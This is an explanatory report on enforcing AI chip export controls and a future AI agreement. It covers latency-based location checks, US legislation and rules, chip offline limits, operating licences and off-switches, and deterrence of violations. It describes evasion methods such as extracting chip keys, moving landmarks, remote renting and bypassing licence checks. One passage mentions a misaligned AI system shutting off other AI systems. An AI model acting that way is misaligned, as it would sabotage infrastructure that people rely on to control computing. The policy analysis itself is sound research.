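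Whether an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out China depends on where the landmark is. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland, so a chip that answers a landmark there within 10 milliseconds cannot be in either place, whichever speed is assumed. Bangkok is about 830 kilometres from the southern tip of China's Yunnan province. To rule out Yunnan, the chip would have to answer a landmark in Bangkok within about 8 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 5.5 at the higher speed. Several landmarks around a region narrow down the location further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

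The satellite positioning used in phones would locate chips more exactly, but Transformer notes that its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. The delay method's imprecision also appeals to operators, who may not want to disclose exactly where their chips are. The method works as a check on borders, though a chip that moves from one building in Johor to another, or across the strait to Singapore, will probably pass.

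### What the location check misses

A chip in a crate or a storeroom cannot respond to a landmark, so remote location checks don't work at all when custody is weakest. During shipping, inspectors have to rely on seals, documents and the deadline for installation. A tracking device in the crate can help, but it reports the location of the crate, and a smuggler can take the chips and leave the device in the warehouse.

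A smuggler who has taken a chip to China will have no reason to let it respond to the location check, so the usual sign of diversion would be a chip that has stopped responding, rather than one that responds from the wrong country. If every chip has to respond daily, the check can reveal this within a day. But chips also stop responding because of repairs, power cuts and network faults, so somebody has to decide how long a chip can go without responding. Rules on disconnecting chips cover that decision and whether to disable a chip that turns up elsewhere.

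Spoofing requires attacking one of the parts the measurement depends on. A violator who extracted a chip's secret key could leave the key near the landmark and take the chip abroad. Extracting the key is probably beyond most smugglers but within reach of a state that can open the enclosure. A violator could also attack the landmark or secretly move it, although measuring its distance from other landmarks could reveal the move.

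### Costs and Nvidia's software

The remote check would be cheap. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, or at most the price of about 420 chips. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google, so existing data centres might be able to provide the landmarks for less.

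These estimates leave out the cost of the people who would investigate alarms. If one chip in 10,000 failed its check each day for an innocent reason, a worldwide scheme covering 20.2 million chips would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. Most would end when the chip came back online, but even a few dozen visits a day to investigate the rest would cost far more than the servers.

Nvidia has built part of such a system. According to TRT World, sources first described it to reporters as optional software that customers would install themselves. It used the chips' security features and measured delays to Nvidia's servers. The company planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support two older generations.

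Eastland reports that Nvidia has announced it will require some customers to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional. The requirement will apply to "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The software can track where processors are for US government audits.

Checking chip locations this way should help most with companies that have a business to lose. A contract with a neocloud does not bind a shell company that bought servers through two resellers, and a program the customer installs is easier to tamper with than firmware. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and would lose sales when it found a violation. For an agreement between rival states, the servers that check location would need different owners, because China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word on where Chinese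 or American chips are.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, whose sources said its text had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, so the Chip Security Act was not law.

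The version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that is exported, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. If the final bill keeps this wording and becomes law in December 2026, the requirement would start by December 2027. It would not apply to chips already abroad unless somebody sells or exports them again.

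The term "mechanism" is broad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals as ways to comply. These differ greatly in strength, so the Act's effect will depend on which option the Commerce Department chooses. A location signal limits where the chip can be, but a company's statement may be only another document that a smuggler can forge.

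Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" in the committee's text on audits, because operators can prepare for any visit they can predict. Rehman has no legal training and concedes that the word does not rule out random visits. The department could fix this in its regulations. Rehman also criticizes the one-year deadline, which was only 180 days in the original bill.

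The chip industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

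The government's share of the cost would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That could pay for writing and overseeing the rules, but not for a worldwide corps of inspectors.

### The November 2026 licensing rule

While Congress worked on tracking, BIS changed the rules on where chips may go. It announced an interim final rule on 15 November, which took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). An interim final rule applies while the bureau collects comments and considers changes.

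The rule now requires a licence for most exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the bureau chose these countries because of the risk of diversion and can add others. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The licence requirement also applies to transfers within the five countries, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur may need permission to pass servers to another Malaysian company. This is close to a movement rule for the weakest part of the chain, but it does not cover every move. American export law defines a "transfer" as a change of user or use, so moving chips between a company's own buildings in the same country does not count.

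Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence to receive chips in the five countries. Instead, the exporter reports these transactions to BIS every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS may learn of a shipment about a month after it left. These reports would give BIS useful sales records, but not continuous information about where the chips are.

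The rule makes exporters do much of the checking. An exporter has to find out how the operator of a foreign data centre vets its customers and who owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. Exporters can therefore no longer avoid responsibility by not asking. But a smuggler can answer with forged papers, and an exporter in California has limited means of checking a customer list from Johor.

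### Malaysia's disclosure duties

In July 2025, Malaysia introduced requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful AI chips of American origin, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Johari said in November 2026 that data centre operators would also have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The duty would cover only chips under US export controls.

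The disclosure duty was not yet in force in December 2026. The government expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The trade ministry does not yet have details on which operators have customers based in China, and many operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Some could not provide them anyway, because they rent out space and power to tenants who bring their own servers.

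A count of imported chips would be a start, but Johari did not say whether operators would have to list serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, an operator could re-export 500 chips and replace them with 500 others. Electricity use could show that a building is almost empty when its owner claims to run thousands of chips there. But it cannot replace a count, because power draw depends on the type of chip and how busy it is. Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from electricity use alone.

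### Papers, shell companies and honest trade

Forged documents and shell companies weaken every version of these rules. Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum civil fine for an American export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum is $200 million, which would deter an established cloud company but not a shell company with no assets and no traceable owner.

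A seller could ask the buyer for a deposit and return it only after the chips had responded from the declared site for a year. The deposit would have to be large to deter smuggling, because smuggled chips can sell for more than their legal price, and it would also tie up honest buyers' money. Sellers could also deliver only to buildings that an inspector had already visited, which would slow only the first order from each new customer.

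Honest companies bear most of the paperwork. A university in Thailand now has to wait while officials review its supplier's application. Under a strict movement rule, a data centre has to give notice before it swaps a faulty tray. Exemptions for repairs and small orders would help, but smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. A registry could counter this by adding up the orders of companies with the same owners or address.

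Rules that are too burdensome could also drive buyers away. Transformer describes the argument that foreign customers who distrust tracked American chips may turn to Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. Huawei lagged far behind in quality and scale when Transformer published this, so the argument was weaker than critics made it sound. It will become stronger if that gap closes, because customers with a good alternative can refuse the rules.

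### Using chips that never move

A company can also use a chip without moving it. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia over the internet, the chips stay in their declared racks and pass every location check, and the cameras record nothing unusual. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed, says it takes its export control obligations extremely seriously.

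For years, many companies thought it was legal to rent chips in data centres outside China to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for chips rose in Southeast Asia after the United States restricted sales to China, as data centres there began to sell computing power to Chinese customers. Chinese companies that could rent chips openly had little reason to pay a smuggler, because renting gave them much of the same benefit with less risk.

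The November rule also requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it has about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA (2026) reports from TechCrunch.

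The rule can also apply to chips that have been in place for years. If a data centre starts to provide that much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, for example to a company elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese one. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier files a report.

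A customer could stay below the threshold and still do a lot of computing. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year, about the size of the training run in Shavit's worldwide calculation. A customer could also rent 700 chips at each of ten sites. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they work as a single pool, so one training run spread across all ten should exceed the threshold, but separate jobs at unconnected sites might not.

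To enforce the limit, BIS has to know who is using the chips, which it can't learn from serial numbers or location checks. It relies on data centres to vet their customers and on exporters to ask about the results. A Chinese company can rent chips through a newly formed firm in a third country, much as smugglers buy them through such firms, but customs officers then have no shipment to inspect. The data centre's billing records may show where the money came from, and its network records may show where the data went. Inspectors would need access to both, and operators are more protective of these records than of their racks.

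The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS now says that one of its existing controls has covered some of these rentals since 2023. If a court rejected this new reading of the law, it might strike down the limits on renting but leave the licences for shipped chips in place. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, has remote-access provisions that could give the restrictions a stronger legal basis.

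## Rules on disconnecting chips

Attestation and location checks work only on a chip that has power and a connection. Rules on disconnecting chips are meant to address this, and they are of two kinds. Offline limits restrict how an operator may take chips out of contact, so that inspectors notice when one stops responding and can find out why. A shutdown power lets an inspector or another authorized party make chips stop working. Offline limits mostly need records and staff, while a shutdown power needs changes to the chip and agreement among states on who may switch off another country's computers.

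### Signals, logs and notice

When a chip stops responding, a remote inspector cannot tell whether it has failed, a technician is servicing it, or somebody is opening its enclosure. The outage is still worth recording, because an operator who wants to work on a chip's circuits will usually have to take it out of its server, which cuts the power.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any chip that misses one. If an enclosure erases its keys after an intrusion, the chip can no longer sign the signal, so the operator can't quietly put it back to work. As with attestation, each signal needs to include a fresh number or a timestamp so the operator can't replay an old one.

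The signals could travel over the separate management network that data centres use to monitor their hardware, so that a fault in the main network would not interrupt them. If each chip sent one signal every five minutes, 100,000 chips would send about 29 million short messages a day, which is light traffic for a data centre.

The logs of power interruptions that Aarne and Petrie propose need no connection, but the device needs a battery inside the enclosure to keep its clock running without mains power. An inspector who relies on a log may not learn of an interruption until the next visit, whereas one who receives a signal can learn of it within minutes.

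An agreement could base several duties on these records. The operator would announce planned maintenance, listing the chips and the expected duration, and report unplanned outages within an hour or so. A chip that sent no signal for longer than a set limit would count as missing, and inspectors would check it before it went back into service.

None of this exposes an operator who tampers with a chip without interrupting its signals. An operator can load altered firmware over the network without leaving a gap in the power log, or extract a chip's key and use it to send the "all OK" signal in the chip's place.

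### When a time limit helps

Suppose the agreement lets a chip stay offline for eight hours before the operator has to account for it. The operator could finish tampering within that limit if the work takes ten minutes, but not if it takes a full day. Longer work might be split across several outages, so the rule should also cap a chip's total time offline over a month.

A limit below ten minutes would turn ordinary repairs into violations. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a machine with 1,168 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, or an average of about seven minutes of downtime a day for each server. Real outages are much less even, and in one case a fault in a chip's control processor put a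 server out of service for 23 hours.

The public evidence does not show how long tampering takes, so an agreement cannot rely only on limiting how long chips may be disconnected. It must also require checks on chips that return. Attestation would reveal a replica or a chip with erased keys, and inspecting the enclosure closely might reveal traces of entry. Tampering that left no trace would pass both checks, however short the time limit. With these checks in place, the limit would mainly determine how soon somebody starts looking for a chip that has not come back.

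### False alarms among 100,000 chips

The fictional data centre replaces about 450 chips a year, which would be easy to check if chips went offline only when they needed replacing. But short outages are far more common.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. It also reports that two chips in a smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s lost contact with their servers in 55 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably have its first network link failure within half an hour, even if each link between a server's network card and a switch lasted five years on average.

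The table scales these rates in proportion to the number of chips.

| Event | Expected rate among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| A chip needs replacing | About 1 a day |
| A chip loses contact with its server | About 7 a day |
| A fault interrupts training, at the Llama 3 rate | About 47 a day |
| A fault interrupts training, at the rate in the 32,000-chip job | About 29 a day with eight chips per server, 58 with four |
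| A network link fails | About 55 a day |

The figure of seven a day comes from only two events, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Some faults also don't interrupt a chip's signal. A memory error can stop a training run while the chip still responds, and a chip with a broken link may still reach the management network. But staff often have to reset the chip or restart its server, which interrupts the signal. At Delta's level of availability, about 500 of the 100,000 chips would be out of service at any moment.

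Suppose there are 50 outages a day, each affecting a server with eight chips. At ten minutes per chip, checking all 400 by hand would take 67 hours, which would require more than eight inspectors working full days. Over a year there would be about 18,000 outages. If the operator used ten of them to tamper with chips, a random check of 300 outages would have only about a 15 per cent chance of including any of the ten.

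Seals and cameras make this manageable. If a server restarts and its electronic seal shows that nobody opened the rack, remote attestation is probably enough, so inspectors can concentrate on racks that somebody opened. If one outage in ten involved an opened rack, they would have 40 chips a day to examine, which one person could do in under seven hours. Offline limits therefore take much less work to enforce at a site that already has good seals. Without seals, inspectors would need a large permanent staff or have to accept most of the operator's explanations.

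### Power cuts and isolated sites

A power cut takes every chip offline at once. Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages at Delta, about one every 107 days. Network problems caused three, file system problems caused two, and maintenance caused two. The eighth occurred when a tornado disturbed the power supply.

If a power cut disconnected 100,000 chips at once, a rule written for single chips would produce 100,000 alarms. An agreement could instead treat the power cut as a single incident with its own procedure. The electricity company could confirm whether the fault came from outside the building, and cameras and seals with their own batteries would show whether anyone had opened the racks. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips before the site returned to normal. They should do this even when the power cut has a plausible explanation, because an operator who can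 arrange a power cut can also have teams ready to take advantage of it.

Long power cuts are also a problem for enclosures whose sensors run on batteries. The designer must decide in advance whether the enclosure disables the chip or leaves it unguarded when the battery runs out. Disabling the chip protects better against tampering, but a storm that cuts power for too long could then ruin a whole hall of expensive hardware.

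Some sensitive sites are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Their chips could send "all OK" signals to a sealed recorder inside the building, which inspectors would read when they visited. A faster option is a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A report with one yes-or-no answer for each of 100,000 chips would be only 12.5 kilobytes, and the operator could read it before sending it out.

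### Licences that expire

An inspector cannot rely on ordering a chip to stop, because the chip may be in an unknown place, offline and shielded from signals (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*). Designers therefore use operating licences, which make a chip stop by itself unless somebody keeps renewing them.

An earlier proposal by the same author, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would add licences through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the file is for that chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the allowance. When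 the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it gets another licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a milder version in which the chip continues at reduced capacity.

The example licence in the firmware proposal allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. Because the licence limits cycles rather than days, an operator could leave chips idle and save up licences to use after the regulator stopped issuing them. Regulators could ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. A secure clock in the chip would also let licences expire on a set date.

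Licences are a promising defence against theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and a smuggler would have to keep applying for licences under false pretences. If inspectors found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing the licences for those serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same response when a location check shows that a chip is in the wrong place.

According to the firmware proposal's estimates, a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and, in the best case, deploy the system within a year. The system could also run on chips already sold if their owners installed the update. Two years later, Ansari still ranked enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

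### How long a licence should last

A short licence limits how much computing an operator can do after a regulator refuses to renew it. The table is for a hypothetical operator with 100,000 H100s, which run at 40 per cent of their peak speed and all have new licences on the day of the refusal.

| Licence length | Renewals per chip each year | Operations possible before the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
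| 1 day | 365 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 1 week | 52 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 12 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 4 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Ansari explains that European Union law treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. These chips could perform that many operations in just under three days. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But a licence that lasts through a three-day network failure would also give a fleet this large enough time to finish a substantial training run. A fleet of 10,000 chips would need a month for the same run, so regulators could give smaller operators longer licences at little extra risk.

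Frequent renewal also creates more chances for failure. Thousands of chips work in sync during training, so one chip that stops can halt the whole job. If daily renewal worked 99.999 per cent of the time, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have one failure a day on average. Letting each chip store a spare licence would prevent most of these stoppages, but an operator who defied the regulator could also use the spares to keep running.

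Chips don't need an internet connection to be licensed. The owner of an isolated site can collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator from another building and carry the licences in on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne suggest using an inward data diode, which would let in frequent renewals without letting any data out by the same route.

### Off-switches inside the chip

A firmware licence has few points of failure, and an attacker who defeats one may defeat the whole system. Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as part of its arithmetic or the routing of data. A design with 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an H100.

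Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a signature valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse it. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then reduces the allowance as the chip works. It stores no secret key for an attacker to steal. To use the chip without permission, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

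This design makes isolation and power cuts harder to handle. Petrie puts the outgoing random numbers at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, which would total about a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. The operator of a secret site would worry about letting these numbers leave, because encrypted secrets look like random numbers. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a blackout, every chip would need a new licence before it could do any work, and nobody could have stored one in advance. Under the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its current licence, but it can start again with a spare.

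### Why licences depend on the enclosure

An operator who can open a chip's enclosure may be able to alter the licence check, the usage counter or the record of old licences. Weak tamper protection could therefore undermine licences too, although they are meant to help in that situation by stopping chips that an operator will no longer let anyone inspect. An operator who had bypassed the check could keep applying for licences so that the regulator noticed nothing. The firmware proposal acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat its scheme, but expresses the hope that they would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

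Embedded off-switches reduce dependence on the enclosure, because an attacker who gets through it must still defeat thousands of separate circuits. Ansari considers this design a weakness too, because the circuits lie exposed across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend. Petrie treats a state openly attacking its own chips as a more ambitious case, and recommends adding secure enclosures.

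An operating licence is therefore a strong measure against a smuggler, but it works against a state only until the state defeats it. That delay could still be useful if other countries were ready to respond. It might be very short if the state had secretly developed a way to defeat the licence before breaking the agreement.

### Sabotage and accidents

An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would eventually disable every chip that relied on them, and one who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Each backup copy protects against destruction but gives a thief another target. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, certified hardware for storing the keys, and separate keys for different batches of chips. An enemy could also cut the connection between a data centre and the licensing service, then wait for the licences to run out.

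*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the security of off-switch infrastructure as an open research question. The attackers it mentions include human hackers and a misaligned AI system that shuts off other AI systems.

Accidental faults could do similar damage on a smaller scale. If each of 10,000 blocks on a chip had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1 per cent of chips would develop a fault. In the fictional data centre, that would be 1,000 chips a year, more than twice the number it ordinarily replaces. Petrie argues that manufacturers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. Each block would have to be very reliable, because using so many makes a chip harder to attack but also more likely to develop a fault.

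### Who holds the keys

Coercion is a harder objection to answer, because the shutdown power would be working as intended. Whoever can refuse a licence can threaten to do so over a trade dispute or a war. Aarne and Petrie distinguish fixed rules, which apply equally and predictably to every user, from discretionary powers to restrict particular users' devices. A licence can support either, but many states would find discretionary powers unacceptable in chips that run their armed forces or public services.

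China has already raised a similar concern about existing chips. In 2025 its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether features such as location verification could act as back doors, giving the United States access to secure systems. TRT World reported that Nvidia firmly denied this. In a blog post that August, the company wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors.

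Neither the questioning nor Nvidia's denial proves whether a back door exists. Location software that a customer installs is also very different from a mechanism that stops the chip. But an operating licence would openly give its issuer the power to stop chips, which China suspected the United States of wanting. Nvidia can already sign new firmware for its chips, but an operator can decline to install it. Under a licence system, the operator would have no such choice, because the chips would stop unless the issuer renewed the licence. Nvidia's position is also a practical obstacle, since off-switches would need the help of the leading chip designers.

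One proposed safeguard is to require approval from several parties. Petrie and Aarne describe a rule under which at least *k* of *n* parties must sign a change to the chip's instructions, so that no single government can impose new restrictions. The firmware proposal suggests a similar rule for licences, which perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators would have to sign.

For licences, however, a higher *k* makes a shutdown easier. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. If there are two rival blocs and both must sign, either can shut down the other's chips. If only one signature is required, each bloc can keep licensing its own chips, and neither can shut down the other's. With five parties and three required signatures, three parties would have to refuse to block a licence. That balance works only if some of the five are independent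 of both blocs, and neutral parties whom everyone trusts are hard to find.

Rivals could also put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differed. This would make it harder for either side to exploit a back door in its own processor. But anyone who compromised just one processor could then sabotage the chip by making the outputs differ.

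Petrie and Aarne discuss another safeguard, a minimum level of function that nobody can revoke. A chip without a current licence would slow down but keep working, so refusing a licence would do less harm to hospitals or banks. The level is hard to choose. At 10 per cent of normal speed, 100,000 H100s could still perform 10^25 operations in about a month, but a much lower minimum might not keep essential services running. A limit on how many unlicensed chips could work together might be better, since large training runs need many linked chips and many everyday services do not. Any minimum would have to be permanent to reassure anyone, and nobody could then repair a security flaw in the permanent part without the operator's cooperation.

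## Diplomatic and economic responses to violations

An inspection can find an altered chip and an operating licence can delay its use, but neither makes the violator worse off. If other governments do nothing when they learn of a violation, the violator keeps its gains and can expect no penalty next time. States that kept to the agreement because they thought cheating would be punished then have less reason to continue.

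Technical proposals tend to take the response to violations for granted. Aarne and Petrie's plans for protecting flexHEG devices concentrate on detection and assume that states can deter detectable attacks through "various forms of retaliation". Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties outside the scope of their comparison. Past arms-control disputes suggest that the assumption about deterrence is weak, because governments have known about violations for years without penalizing the violator much.

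### From an anomaly to a response

Suppose inspectors sample 300 chips in the fictional data centre, and two fail attestation and have scratched enclosures. This anomaly may be innocent, since faulty chips can fail attestation and careless technicians can scratch enclosures. The inspectors seal the racks, save the camera recordings and ask the operator for an explanation. The agreement needs a deadline for the answer, because an operator could use a delay to conceal a violation.

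If the explanation is poor, the inspectors can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine checks to other buildings, chips or records. If the host state refuses, that doesn't prove it cheated, but an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation, so that nobody has to prove what the inspectors would have found.

The next step is to establish who was responsible. Inspectors may be able to show that somebody opened the two chips, but not who ordered it. It could have been a dishonest employee, the company, the host government, or a foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal a model. Punishing a company for something its government ordered will not stop the government. An intelligence agency may know who gave the order but refuse to publish the evidence because that would expose its source.

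Inspectors would have their findings in three weeks if these steps took two days for an explanation, five for access on the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable and two weeks for laboratory work. The decision on how to respond has no such time limit. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of governors, which can refer a state to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could veto sanctions against itself for breaking an agreement on AI chips.

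### What governments can do

| Response | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | The violator can stop without public embarrassment, and the evidence stays secret | It costs the violator little, and talks can drag on |
| Public accusation | It warns other countries and prepares them for stronger measures | The violator can deny it and demand evidence that the accuser does not want to publish |
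| Extra inspections, or switching off the suspect chips | It can restore confidence and is easy to reverse | The violator has to cooperate |
| Suspended chip supply | A few governments can order it quickly | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Sanctions on companies, banks or trade | They can cause large losses | They take time to hurt, and they also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Withheld operating licences | Existing chips stop within days | A state may defeat the licence check, and others may fear coercion |
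| Ending one's own restraint | It needs nobody's permission | It ends the agreement and may start a race |
| Sabotage or force | It can destroy what the violator gained | It can start a war and end inspections |

A handful of governments could stop most new supply of AI chips because production is so concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Suspending supplies would leave existing chips in place, and these would wear out slowly. If the fictional data centre lost chips at the rate the American supercomputing centre replaced them, 0.45 per cent a year, it would lose about 2,250 of its 100,000 chips in five years.

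The threat to withhold chips also works only on a country that still expects to buy them. The United States already blocks sales of its newest chips to China, so it has less to withhold. If the United States were the violator, nobody could cut it off from Nvidia, so China would need another form of pressure, such as the export controls on rare earths that it used during the 2025 trade dispute.

Withholding licences would affect existing chips, but a violator could also benefit from it. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips. If that state could also block the updates that every protected device needs, it could refuse to sign them and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. One remedy is to let a single party extend the life of the current software, but a party could then secretly extend an old version after everyone had agreed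 to a stricter one.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman compares the fear that the United States could switch off other countries' chips with European worries about the American F-35 fighter. The aircraft's users depend on maintenance and software updates that the United States controls, even though it has no secret off-switch.

### How large the penalty has to be

A simple condition shows how much the response matters. Cheating does not pay on average if

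q·r·L > G

where *q* is the chance that others detect the violation and attribute it correctly, *r* the chance that they then carry out the response, *L* the loss the response imposes and *G* the gain from cheating. The condition assumes that the violator keeps *G* even when punished, as it would keep a model it had already trained.

With *q* at 0.95 and *r* at 0.3, the product is 0.285, so *L* must exceed about 3.5 times *G*.

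| Detection and attribution (*q*) | Response carried out (*r*) | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.5 times the gain |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 times the gain |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 times the gain |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.8 times the gain |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.2 times the gain |

A coalition that responds to only three in ten of the violations it detects would leave most violations unanswered even if its inspections caught every one. If it responded to six in ten, it could answer the same share of all violations with inspections that caught and attributed only half of them. An agreement among allies on how to respond to inspection results may therefore deter more violations than money spent on a better sampling programme.

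Difficulty in attributing violations can also make *q* much lower than the detection rates in a sampling table. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered chip but only a 70 per cent chance of establishing who was responsible, *q* is about 0.67, and the necessary loss rises to five times the gain.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. If an honest state faces a probability *f* of a false finding, and that finding would bring the same response as a true one, the condition for deterrence becomes (*q* − *f*)·*r*·*L* > *G*. A 5 per cent chance of a false finding raises the necessary loss from 3.5 to 3.7 times the gain. The risk of false findings may do more harm by discouraging honest states from joining.

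These values are hard to estimate in practice. A government that believes a secret AI project will make it the dominant world power may put *G* so high that no sanction could match it. *r* also tends to fall as *L* rises, since the penalties that hurt a large economy most also hurt its trading partners. Threatening a severe penalty can therefore deter less than threatening a moderate one that everybody expects to be imposed.

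### When the penalty is a race

Aarne and Petrie model a different response. Two rival powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each can comply or secretly cheat. If one detects the other cheating, it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model includes no sanctions, so a power has reason not to cheat only if it wants to avoid that race.

They give continued cooperation a value of 1. *U(W)* is the value of winning the race relative to that, *P(doom)* the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *P(W|D)* the probability that the side that cheats first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating is then worse than cooperating if

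U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In one example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Fast detection keeps that chance near one half, because the other side can start racing before it falls far behind. A slow response would raise the cheater's chance of winning even if detection were immediate.

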